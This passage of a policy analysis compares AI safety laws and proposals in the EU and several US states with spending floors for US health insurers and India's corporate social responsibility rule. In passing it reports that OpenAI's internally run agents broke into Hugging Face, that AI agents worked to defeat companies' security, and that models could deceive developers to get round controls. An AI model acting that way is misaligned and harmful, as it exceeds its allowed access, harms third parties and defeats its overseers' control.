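Limited staff and access to models also constrain the Commission. The New Indian Express reports that the AI Office has around 125 people, while Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls. It is now building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. It does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules.

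### Too prescriptive or too vague

Companies complain that the code controls too much of how they work. Meta objected that it went beyond the Act, and Google signed while warning that slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. The outside evaluations and the 20 days of testing can delay a release, which hurts a developer when competitors launch new models every few weeks. The security appendix is the most detailed part and even names a technical standard for how devices log on to a network.

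The drafters gave signatories some flexibility in meeting the detailed requirements. A signatory can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same aim, use unusual methods if it can justify them, and reuse earlier assessments that still apply. Smaller companies can provide less detailed reports. Since the chapter names no specific test and sets no budget, the complaint applies much more strongly to security than to evaluation.

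Critics on the other side find the duties too vague to enforce. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify what they could require after an incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that requests for information are necessary but not enough. The requirement for "adequate" resources is also hard to enforce before an incident, because a developer that spent too little can defend its choice as a matter of judgement, and the AI Office needs skilled staff to prove that the spending was inadequate.

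The vagueness of "adequate" has an advantage, because the standard can rise as models advance, while a figure for compute or staff chosen in July 2025 could not. The AI Office could also define the word more precisely without amending the code, because it receives descriptions of the resources that each developer gave its evaluators. For each kind of test, it should publish a figure near the top of the range it has accepted, without naming companies. If it published the whole range, the most cautious developers might see that they were spending more than they had to and cut back.

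## American laws built on each developer's own safety plan

The EU's code leaves the amount of testing to judgement but tells developers when to test and what their evaluators need. American states have left more to the companies. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and is then legally required to follow it, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on what the company wrote.

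### Writing a plan and keeping to it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to a state Assembly committee summary. The required subjects include how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, works with outside parties and prevents theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Kodama and Chen. The developer decides the rest, such as which tests to run and what result counts as dangerous. California can fine it up to $1 million each time it violates these published decisions.

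California can also fine a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or does not report an incident. These grounds for a fine do not include spending too little on safety, and the New York and Illinois laws do not appear to set a spending level either. CSIS found four duties in all nine of the laws, bills and codes it compared: writing a safety plan, assessing risks, reducing them and publishing the plan.

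A developer could still put a budget into its own framework. If OpenAI had written its pledge of 20 percent of its compute into an SB 53 framework, California could have fined it for giving the team less. That risk gives a company's lawyers a good reason to leave out numbers and promise "appropriate resources" instead, since such a vague promise is almost impossible to violate.

The fine is small for companies of this size. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 24 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules might lose more money from customers leaving than from the fines. But a developer that saved a month of testing by ignoring its framework would probably still gain financially.

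New York's law is similar to California's, but Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Both laws are meant to prevent catastrophes. CSIS found that every current state bill sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, between 50 and 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

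Neither state requires developers to let outsiders test their models. Developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. According to CSIS, an early version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to allow outside testing, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the version the governor signed. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

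Illinois kept a narrow outside check. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, explains that an auditor visits once a year, mainly to see whether the developer has followed its own guidelines and made the disclosures the law requires. If a developer's framework promised one afternoon of testing for help with biological weapons, and the developer spent one afternoon on it, the auditor would have to report that the developer had followed its framework.

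### Judging the plan as well as the company

CSIS compared American bills up to June 2026 and concluded that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and several proposals in the following months went well beyond existing company practice.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, keeps the company-written framework but has someone else judge it. The duties depend on size:

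- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about it and report safety incidents, whatever their revenue.
- A developer with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to retain a verifier that the Department of Commerce has licensed. About five companies are that large.

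According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that is wary of the bill, the verifier would assess whether the framework, followed exactly as written, would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The assessment would include risk from the company's internal use of the model. A framework that promised only one afternoon of testing would fail.

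The bill would also revive the idea of shutting models down, which state legislators had dropped. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that catastrophe was imminent. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, a much larger penalty than SB 53's. The July text, however, provided no money for the new office that would run all this.

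OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

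They also differ over state law. The July text would stop states from setting their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, overriding most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Trahan's revision of 19 November would let states keep laws that are more protective. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so she may have more support in January, but a bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

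Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover a developer that passed either its revenue limit or its research-spending limit, while the FRONTIER Act's top tier requires both. A laboratory that spent $10 billion before it had anything to sell would avoid the licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act but could fall under Anthropic's bill. Anthropic has come to favor stricter regulation. CSIS counts the framework the company recommended to legislators in 2025 among the lightest it examined, and was surprised that the framework left out security measures, which all the others included. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the newer draft.

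### Massachusetts and the four-month evaluation

The toughest testing duty is in a Massachusetts economic development bill. The state Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment by Senator Rush, would separate risk reporting, compliance audits and model evaluations, which other laws combine. A large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days. An auditor would check once a year that the developer had complied with the law and its own framework. An independent evaluator would directly assess the danger from the developer's models at least every 120 days.

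The risk report would have to cover the models a developer has released and any internal model that is materially more capable. It would have to estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. The evaluator would then get access to the company's most capable models and the unredacted report, and assess each kind of catastrophe and how far the models can automate AI research. The evaluator would also record any disagreement with the company's claims and publish its findings within 30 days.

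Each risk report triggers an evaluation within 30 days, and evaluations can be no more than 120 days apart. A developer that reported every 180 days would therefore need about four evaluations a year, but it could have only three if it reported every 120 days.

The amendment sets how often evaluations must happen, but it sets no minimum for the evaluators' time, staff or compute, and gives no example like the EU's 20 business days. The evaluations would start on 1 January 2027 for developers that already qualify, but the attorney general would have a year to write standards for who may carry them out, so unvetted evaluators could conduct the first few rounds. Ryan points out that the state could not use the findings to halt a company's work. The findings would work by embarrassing the company or by giving customers, investors and courts information to act on.

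Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI told Ryan that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators fear, and that it would prefer other states to follow Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Google sides with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

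Fowler's comparison is fair about the cost but less fair about the need. A car's engine does not change between inspections, but a developer may replace its best model two or three times in a year, so a yearly check could miss a model entirely. OpenAI's point about cyber defence is stronger, but the amendment does not make developers wait for an evaluation before release, so any delay would come from evaluators taking up staff time and attention. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for its enthusiasm, because it already organises its safety policy around regular risk reports and the new duties would probably cost it less than they would cost its rivals.

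The Massachusetts Senate passed the package just after midnight on 24 July, attached to $575.4 million of borrowing, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had not agreed to the AI rules, and Governor Maura Healey had not asked for them. The bill was still with a committee of negotiators in mid-November, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). They have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a text. If they take that long, the law will pass after its audits were supposed to begin.

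### California's second attempt and the White House accord

In September 2026 Newsom signed an order that directed state agencies to recommend stronger rules by 16 November but placed no new duties on developers. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites revelations of apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and of AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security.

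*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI sent in October. Anthropic asked for much the same system as in Massachusetts, with risk reports at least twice a year and evaluators who can see the most capable models and internal information. It also suggested letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model once independent evaluators had confirmed a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI also accepted independent technical evaluation but wanted to keep it separate from the compliance audit. The audit would be annual, while the technical evaluation would happen when serious risks appeared during training, testing or internal use.

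This was a shift for OpenAI, which in August had held up Illinois's compliance audit as the example to follow. The remaining dispute is whether evaluations should follow a calendar or wait for a sign of danger. Waiting saves effort on models that have barely changed, but the developer is usually the first to see a sign of danger, and often the only one, so it would have a good deal of control over when the evaluators arrived. A calendar would require some unnecessary evaluations, but the developer could not postpone them. It seems better to combine the two by setting a maximum gap between evaluations and requiring an extra one whenever a model passes a threshold set in advance.

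The state's recommendations that followed in November go furthest in shifting rule-setting from companies to the state. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could order an immediate shutdown if a catastrophe or a loss of human control looked imminent, and the company could challenge the order in court afterwards.

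None of this is binding yet. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

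The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force. A company that dropped its auditor would break its promise to the president, which may matter a great deal while Trump is interested but not much afterwards.

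| Law or proposal | Outside check | What the outsider judges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None required | – | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | None required | – | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Auditor, yearly | Whether the developer kept to its plan and the law | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Auditor, yearly; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Whether the developer kept to its plan; whether the plan is adequate | In a House committee, under revision |
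| Massachusetts Senate amendment | Auditor, yearly; evaluator, at least every 120 days | Whether the developer complied; how dangerous its models are | Under negotiation until 5 January 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | Licensed verifier, continuing | Models and safeguards, against standards the state sets | Draft legislation |
| White House accord | External auditor | Internal controls | Signed, voluntary |

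### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Each of these checks depends on an outsider who is willing to report bad news about a company that may be its main customer. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at METR, telling California senators that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The remark carries some weight because it comes from someone at one of the best-known evaluators.

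The Massachusetts amendment addresses the pressure with rules on payment. An evaluator could not depend financially on the developer and would have to disclose its other work for the company. The developer could pay reasonable market rates but could not tie payment to the results. These rules would stop a developer from paying for a particular result. They would do little about Saurous's problem, because a developer could pay the full fee for a critical report and then hire a more lenient evaluator four months later.

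Anthropic's submission to California proposed that a shared, state-run fund pay evaluators, instead of the companies they assess paying them directly. The Massachusetts text asks the attorney general to arrange pooled or public funding, which could allow a similar fund. A fund removes the direct payment, but if the developer still picks the evaluator, an evaluator that wants work still has to please the developer.

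California's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies, rather than letting companies choose them, and that it should be able to revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence. Assignment and a shared fund would work best together, since each addresses a pressure that the other doesn't. One risk of assignment is that officials could send a hostile evaluator to a company they dislike, or a friendly one to a company they favour. Drawing names at random from a long enough list of licensed evaluators would remove most of that risk.

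The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to the evaluators. This could work against the rest of the plan. The surcharge would add more to the price of a long, expensive evaluation than to that of a short one, so a developer that must buy an evaluation but can choose its depth would have another reason to choose a less thorough one. A flat levy on each large developer would raise the money without that effect.

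### What self-written plans have achieved

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Requiring a company to follow its own plan offers little protection against such changes, because the company can rewrite the plan instead of violating it.

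The rewrite was only partly a retreat, since it also introduced the risk reports that Anthropic now wants other companies to be required to publish. In place of an unenforceable promise, the public got documents that outsiders can check. Whether that was a good exchange depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise when doing so became difficult. There is reason to doubt it, since three of its rivals have weakened similar pledges. If Anthropic would have broken the promise, its loss is a stronger argument against relying on voluntary pauses than against publishing plans.

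Independent reviewers have found gaps between companies' frameworks and their practices. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI to test models before broad internal use, and the break-in at Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was running internally. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so the law could not have produced a warning before 20 July.

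SB 53 might not have required a report. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, three of its four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, and tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count. An agent that escaped a test and entered another company's computers without hurting anyone would be reportable only if it had used deception to do so. The FRONTIER Act would make loss of control reportable in itself, within 72 hours. California's panel proposed wider reporting and a 48-hour limit. Meanwhile, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

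Disclosure has brought some improvements, most of them indirect. Published frameworks gave reviewers something to grade and legislators something to copy, which is partly why CSIS found the same four duties everywhere. The clearest effect came from disclosing incidents. Newsom's order cites the revelations about AI agents as background, and within two months of the order OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted outside evaluation in writing and the state had proposed standards. The attacks probably did more than the reports to cause this, but legislators could not have written rules for internal use if companies had kept the details to themselves. It is much harder to find a case where publishing a framework made a company run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

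### Self-written rules, uniform rules and incumbents

Under SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, companies write their own safety plans and can be penalized for breaking them, but not for writing weak ones. A critic could call this "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", as Newsom accuses Washington of doing. A careful developer with a detailed framework has more ways to violate the law than a careless one with a vague framework, so the law may encourage companies to write less detailed plans.

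Nearly every proposal still starts from a plan that the company writes, because developers know their models better than any regulator. The pause pledges show that shame is a less reliable safeguard, though defenders of this approach usually argue that a company will be ashamed to explain itself badly in public. A better defense is that the law can let companies write the plan and have someone else judge whether it is good enough, as the FRONTIER Act would.

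OpenAI's complaint about Massachusetts was mainly that state rules differ. Fowler argued that inconsistent rules do not make anyone safer and only create confusion. This is partly right, since a company that files four versions of the same report is not doing more safety work. But some people who want uniformity do not dislike strict rules, and others oppose even light state rules. Utah's HB 286 asked for little more than SB 53 did. It required a public safety plan, incident reports within 15 days and a child protection plan for popular chatbots. The White House wrote in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against, but it then died in the state Senate. Trahan's revision would set a national minimum that states may exceed, which would reduce the number of different rules without making the weakest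 one the limit.

Amuse on X is more worried about who gets to compete. It compares licensed verifiers to bridge inspectors in a town where only three firms qualify, every appointment takes nine months and nobody explains a rejection. The shortage has the effect of a ban, and it hurts newcomers most because established companies can wait. Fixed duties also cost small and large developers roughly the same.

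The thresholds answer part of this objection. A company needs billions in revenue before it has to deal with a licensed verifier, so the requirement would not apply to newcomers. The Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and what kept others out of the market, and Massachusetts would fund new ones. The largest companies also disagree about which rules suit them. Anthropic backs the Massachusetts evaluations, while Google and OpenAI resist them. The worry about queues is harder to dismiss. A company that has just crossed the threshold may be the only serious challenger to the four above it, and a nine-month wait would hurt it more than an evaluator's fee. Congress could address this by giving verifiers a deadline and requiring them to explain any refusal in writing.

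## US health insurers and the minimum share spent on care

AI laws do not appear to set a level of safety spending, so evidence about spending floors has to come from other industries. One of the largest floors applies to American health insurers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums on medical care and on improving its quality. Insurers that spend less must refund the difference to their customers. The rule has applied since 2011, and insurers file detailed accounts every year, so economists can measure how they responded.

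### How the ratio works

The share of premiums that an insurer spends on care is called the medical loss ratio, because insurers count a paid claim as a loss. The minimum is 80 percent for insurance sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for large employers (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, 2026). The rest has to cover administration, marketing and profit. The rule does not apply to plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, which cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through work.

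The federal regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio*, defines the ratio as

medical loss ratio = (claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

Claims are the medical bills the insurer pays. Quality improvement includes work to prevent hospital readmissions, reduce medical errors and promote wellness. Ordinary salaries and advertising count as neither. The regulation adjusts premiums for transfers, such as payments that compensate an insurer whose customers are sicker than average.

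Suppose an insurer in the individual market collects $104 million in premiums and pays $4 million in taxes and fees. It spends $75 million on claims and $1 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is 76/100, or 76 percent, which is 4 points below the 80 percent minimum. It therefore owes customers 4 percent of $100 million, or an average of $200 each if it has 20,000 customers. Dividing claims by premiums alone would have given 72.1 percent, so the two adjustments raise the ratio by almost four points.

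The actual calculation averages an insurer's ratios over three years, so an insurer with ratios of 76, 80 and 84 percent on equal premiums would owe no rebate. The calculation also pools all of an insurer's business in one market within a state, so the insurer can offset a plan that pays out little with one that pays out a lot.

### Profit as a share of spending

The rule limits an insurer's margin but not its total profit. If it pays $80 in claims, it can charge $100 and keep $20 for overhead and profit. If it pays $88, it can charge $110 and keep $22, so each extra dollar of claims lets it keep another 25 cents, as long as customers will pay the higher premium. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compare this with the old way of regulating electricity and water companies, which let a company charge its costs plus a markup and so gave it a reason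 to inflate its costs.

The rule also weakens the reward for keeping costs down. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums, pays $80 in claims and has $12 of overhead. It could spend another $3 on staff who bargain with hospitals and check claims, which would cut claims to $75.

| | Claims | Overhead | Refund | Profit | What customers pay after the refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum, with the extra staff | $75 | $15 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
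| No minimum, without them | $80 | $12 | $0 | $8 | $100 |
| 80 percent minimum, with the extra staff | $75 | $15 | $5 | $5 | $95 |
| 80 percent minimum, without them | $80 | $12 | $0 | $8 | $100 |

Without a minimum, the staff save the insurer more than they cost. With one, the $5 they save goes to customers, so the insurer gains $3 by dismissing them. Cicala and colleagues build the same incentive into a model of a single insurer that chooses its price and how hard it works to hold down costs. When the minimum binds, the insurer makes less effort and its total claims rise. Premiums could rise or fall, because the limit on the margin pushes them down and higher costs push them up.

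### What happened to claims and premiums

Before the Act, twenty-nine states had their own minimum ratios, but the median was only 65 percent. When approving premiums, states mostly checked what insurers forecast rather than what they later spent. In states that required 75 percent or more in the individual market, plans that missed the minimum still accounted for over 40 percent of coverage in 2010. The federal rule was stricter because it applied to actual spending.

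Cicala and colleagues used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment. They collected insurers' accounts for 2005 to 2013, broken down by state and market, and averaged each insurer's ratio over the five years before the rule to measure how far it fell below the new minimum. They then compared insurers below the minimum with those that already met it, before and after 2011, allowing for each insurer's usual level and for different trends in the two groups. They stopped in 2013 because the Act changed the individual market in many other ways in 2014.

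The table gives their estimates for the individual market, based on 184 insurers. Each figure is the change among insurers that had been below the minimum, relative to the others.

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Single estimate for all three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical loss ratio, in percentage points | +6.6 | +8.2 | +9.4 | +7.3 |
| Claims per customer | +4.8% | +9.5% | +11.2% | +6.8% |
| Premiums per customer | −3.6% | −1.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |

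Insurers raised their ratios by about as much as they had fallen short of the minimum, roughly eight points on average, mainly by paying out more in claims. None of the premium changes in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero. That was a poor result for the rule's sponsors, because the section of the Act that created it is titled "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage".

Cicala and colleagues conclude that premiums were unaffected, which is slightly too strong for the early years. Their estimates, taken at face value, imply that lower premiums account for about a quarter of the rise in the ratio over the three years, and for less than a tenth by 2013. When they used each insurer's exact distance from the minimum, they found a statistically clear premium cut in 2011 that had shrunk by more than half by 2013. They suggest that insurers found it easier to cut prices at first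 and adjusted their costs later.

Claims in the group market rose by about 2 percent, but that estimate is imprecise. The accounts combined small and large employers until 2010, so it was hard to tell which insurers were below their minimum.

The higher claims could have come from sicker customers, more generous coverage or less effort to control costs. Cicala and colleagues think the first is unlikely. Even if the affected insurers had gained 20 percent more customers, about the most their data allow, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to explain the rise. They could not separate the effects of the other two. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of their own pockets. If so, customers got better insurance for similar premiums, and the rule did some good even though it didn't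 cut prices. If insurers mostly paid hospitals more for the same care, hospitals benefited instead of customers.

The design also cannot show the rule's effect on the whole industry, because it compares affected insurers with insurers that already complied. If the compliant insurers changed their prices as well, the study would measure only the difference between the two groups' changes.

There is much less evidence about whether the rule drove insurers out of the market. The government planned for the possibility. The original regulation, in the Federal Register (2010), included a procedure for adjusting the minimum in a state's individual market, and the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2014) has a table of waivers for those markets. Cicala and colleagues did not study exit. They left out insurers missing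 from the federal database, so a company that quit before federal reporting began would not be in their sample. Insurers with fewer than 1,000 customers are exempt, which probably helps newcomers.

### Overhead reported as quality improvement

An insurer can also raise its ratio on paper by moving administrative costs into the numerator, most obviously as quality improvement, since the same nurse or computer system may serve both patients and the insurer's own billing. Cicala and colleagues checked whether this could explain their result. Quality spending was about 1 percent of premiums, and all the permitted adjustments together raised the ratio by two points more for insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds. Relabelling may therefore have helped some insurers meet the minimum, but it cannot explain most of the seven-point rise.

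Even so, insurers interpreted the category very differently. According to ACA Signups' *NBPP 2023 Part 6*, a guide to the rules for 2023, some counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of staff who did the quality work. Others added a share of their general overhead, marketing, office space and computer systems. The federal government tightened the accounting in two steps:

- In 2021 it ended an option that let insurers claim 0.8 percent for quality improvement automatically. It also made them deduct all discounts from drug manufacturers from their claims, starting with the 2022 accounts, according to Wakely's *Summary of Provisions of HHS' Final 2022 Notice* (2021).
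- In 2022 it limited quality improvement to directly related costs, starting with 2023 policies. The Wisconsin Hospital Association's *New Standards for Plans, Networks in Exchange Marketplace for 2023* (2022) gives an estimate that this would raise refunds or cut premiums by about $49.8 million a year.

That estimate is only about a twentieth of the $958 million that insurers refunded in 2024. But the government took more than a decade to settle what belonged in the category, and in the meantime insurers that interpreted it strictly were at a disadvantage. The consultancy Myers and Stauffer notes that the category's vagueness had led to wide differences in what insurers reported, and that the government extended the limit on indirect costs to plans in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

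### Paying doctors the insurer owns

An insurer whose parent company also owns clinics can raise its ratio by paying those clinics more for the same care, without misclassifying anything. The whole payment counts as a medical claim, but part of it returns to the parent company as the clinics' profit. The insurer in the earlier example owed a refund of $4 million on claims of $75 million. If $30 million of those claims went to its parent's clinics, raising the clinics' prices by about 13 percent would eliminate the refund.

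Researchers have concentrated on UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, the largest private health insurer in the United States, and Optum, which has more than 90,000 employed or affiliated doctors. Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, used price files that insurers must publish to examine what UnitedHealthcare paid for common and expensive procedures in 2024. Optum's clinics might charge every insurer more, so they compared the gap between Optum and other practices at UnitedHealthcare with the same gap at rival insurers. On this measure, UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 17 percent more, and 61 percent more where it had at least a quarter of the market, according to *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers* in Becker's ASC Review. About 60 percent of Optum's $253 billion revenue in 2024 came from business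 with UnitedHealthcare.

UnitedHealth rejects the finding, saying that it pays Optum in line with other providers and that the study "cherry-picks data and is flat-out wrong" (BenefitsPRO, 2025).

The study's evidence for a price gap is stronger than its evidence for the motive behind it. Arnold and Fulton also raise the concern that an insurer with its own clinics may shut out rival practices, and a gap that widens with market share could fit that explanation. Inflating claims to avoid refunds helps only an insurer near or below the minimum, but the average ratio in 2025, before the adjustments, was 87 percent for small employers and 91 percent for large ones. A price gap that grew as an insurer approached the minimum would be much stronger evidence of gaming.

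The evidence from Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older Americans, is also mixed. These plans have an 85 percent minimum. If a plan misses it for three or more consecutive years, the government can make it repay the difference or stop enrolling new customers, according to AIR (2026). AIR also lists payments to affiliated providers as a way around the rule. But *Most hospitals with vertically integrated MA plans charge similar prices* (Mackleby et al., 2026) found that hospitals with their own plans charged those plans only 5.3 percent more on average than they charged outside plans for the same procedure.

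Some insurer payments are not tied to a particular treatment, which makes them harder to check against a market price. In five states that set targets for health care costs, such payments rose by an average of 40.4 percent in 2023, according to an analysis by the consultancy Bailit Health described in Becker's Payer Issues' *Viewpoint*. Insurers may have good reasons for these payments, such as rewarding doctors who keep patients healthy, so the growth does not prove that insurers are gaming the rule. But a regulator who compares only the prices of procedures would miss a growing part of the money.

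### The case for the rule

Insurers refunded $14.4 billion between 2012 and 2025, and McGough and colleagues expect another $759 million in 2026. In 2025, refunds averaged $233 per person with individual coverage. People insured through an employer may receive only part of their refund, because the employer can split it with them or use it to reduce the next year's premiums.

The refunds are small compared with what customers pay. Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026) puts them at $1.64 billion for 2024, about a third of one percent of premiums in the three markets. Defenders can fairly reply that the rule matters most when insurers overcharge. Insurers raised individual premiums steeply in 2018 and paid record refunds of $2.5 billion in 2020. They raised individual premiums by more than 20 percent for 2026, and customers will get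 some of that back if insurers overestimated their costs. Refunds also understate the rule's effect, because an insurer that changes its business to meet the minimum stops paying them. The share of people with individual policies in plans below 80 percent fell from 52 percent in 2010 to 30 percent in 2013.

Overhead seems to have fallen too. Cicala and colleagues estimate that affected insurers in the individual market cut administrative spending by about 14 percent, although they had detailed figures for only one year before the rule and call the result suggestive. Earlier studies, which mostly compared 2010 with the next two years, also found higher ratios, especially among for-profit insurers. Urban Institute researchers titled one of them "Increased Efficiency and Value to Consumers". Lower overhead is a clear gain if insurers cut advertising, but a loss if they cut the staff who negotiated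 prices.

The government's estimate of savings is less persuasive. According to Cicala and colleagues, the agency that runs the rule takes current claims and calculates what premiums would have been at insurers' pre-2011 ratios of claims to premiums. If an insurer used to pay $72 in claims for every $100 in premiums, and now pays $80 while still charging $100, the agency would calculate that it would otherwise have charged $111, so customers have saved $11. Those customers have saved nothing on premiums, though they may have received more care. The agency assumes that the rule did not raise claims, but Cicala and colleagues' main finding is that it did.

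The federal government asked in its proposed rules for 2027 whether to adjust the minimum for individual policies. CMS's summary of the rules it adopted in May, *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026), lists no such change.

### From medical claims to safety research

A required safety share would give AI developers some of the same incentives. Under a 20 percent floor on research compute, each unit that counts as safety permits four units of other research. A developer that wants to expand would favour safety work that is easy to scale up, and would gain little from finding a way to do it with less compute. It might also buy safety research from a related company at an inflated price, which auditors looking for relabelled jobs would miss. The insurance rule's three-year average is worth copying, because one large training run can distort a shorter period.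 Its enforcement would be harder to copy. Insurers file standard accounts for each state and market, and Cicala and colleagues needed those accounts to detect the change in claims. AI developers have no common categories for compute. A medical claim also records a patient, a treatment and a provider, so an auditor can usually recognise care even when the price is too high. Safety research has no equivalent record. Insurers and regulators spent years disputing a category worth about 1 percent of premiums, whereas an AI developer could dispute almost everything that counts towards its safety share.

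## India's law requiring 2 percent of profit for social causes

Since April 2014, section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 has required large companies to spend at least 2 percent of their profits on social causes such as schools and clinics, which Indian law calls corporate social responsibility. Only Mauritius had set such a minimum before, according to *Beyond disclosure*, a study of Indian firms' social and environmental ratings. The required spending is closer to a donation than that of US health insurers, which must spend most of their premiums on the product they sell. Some Indian firms were already giving well over 2 percent, so the law offers a rare chance to see how a new minimum affects firms that exceed it.

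### Who has to spend, and on what

The law covers any company operating in India, including private and foreign-owned ones, that crosses one of three thresholds: a net profit of 50 million rupees (about $770,000), sales of 10 billion rupees (about $154 million) or a net worth of 5 billion rupees (about $77 million). The profit threshold brings in the most firms. About half of the companies in the financial database used in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) were above the profit threshold.

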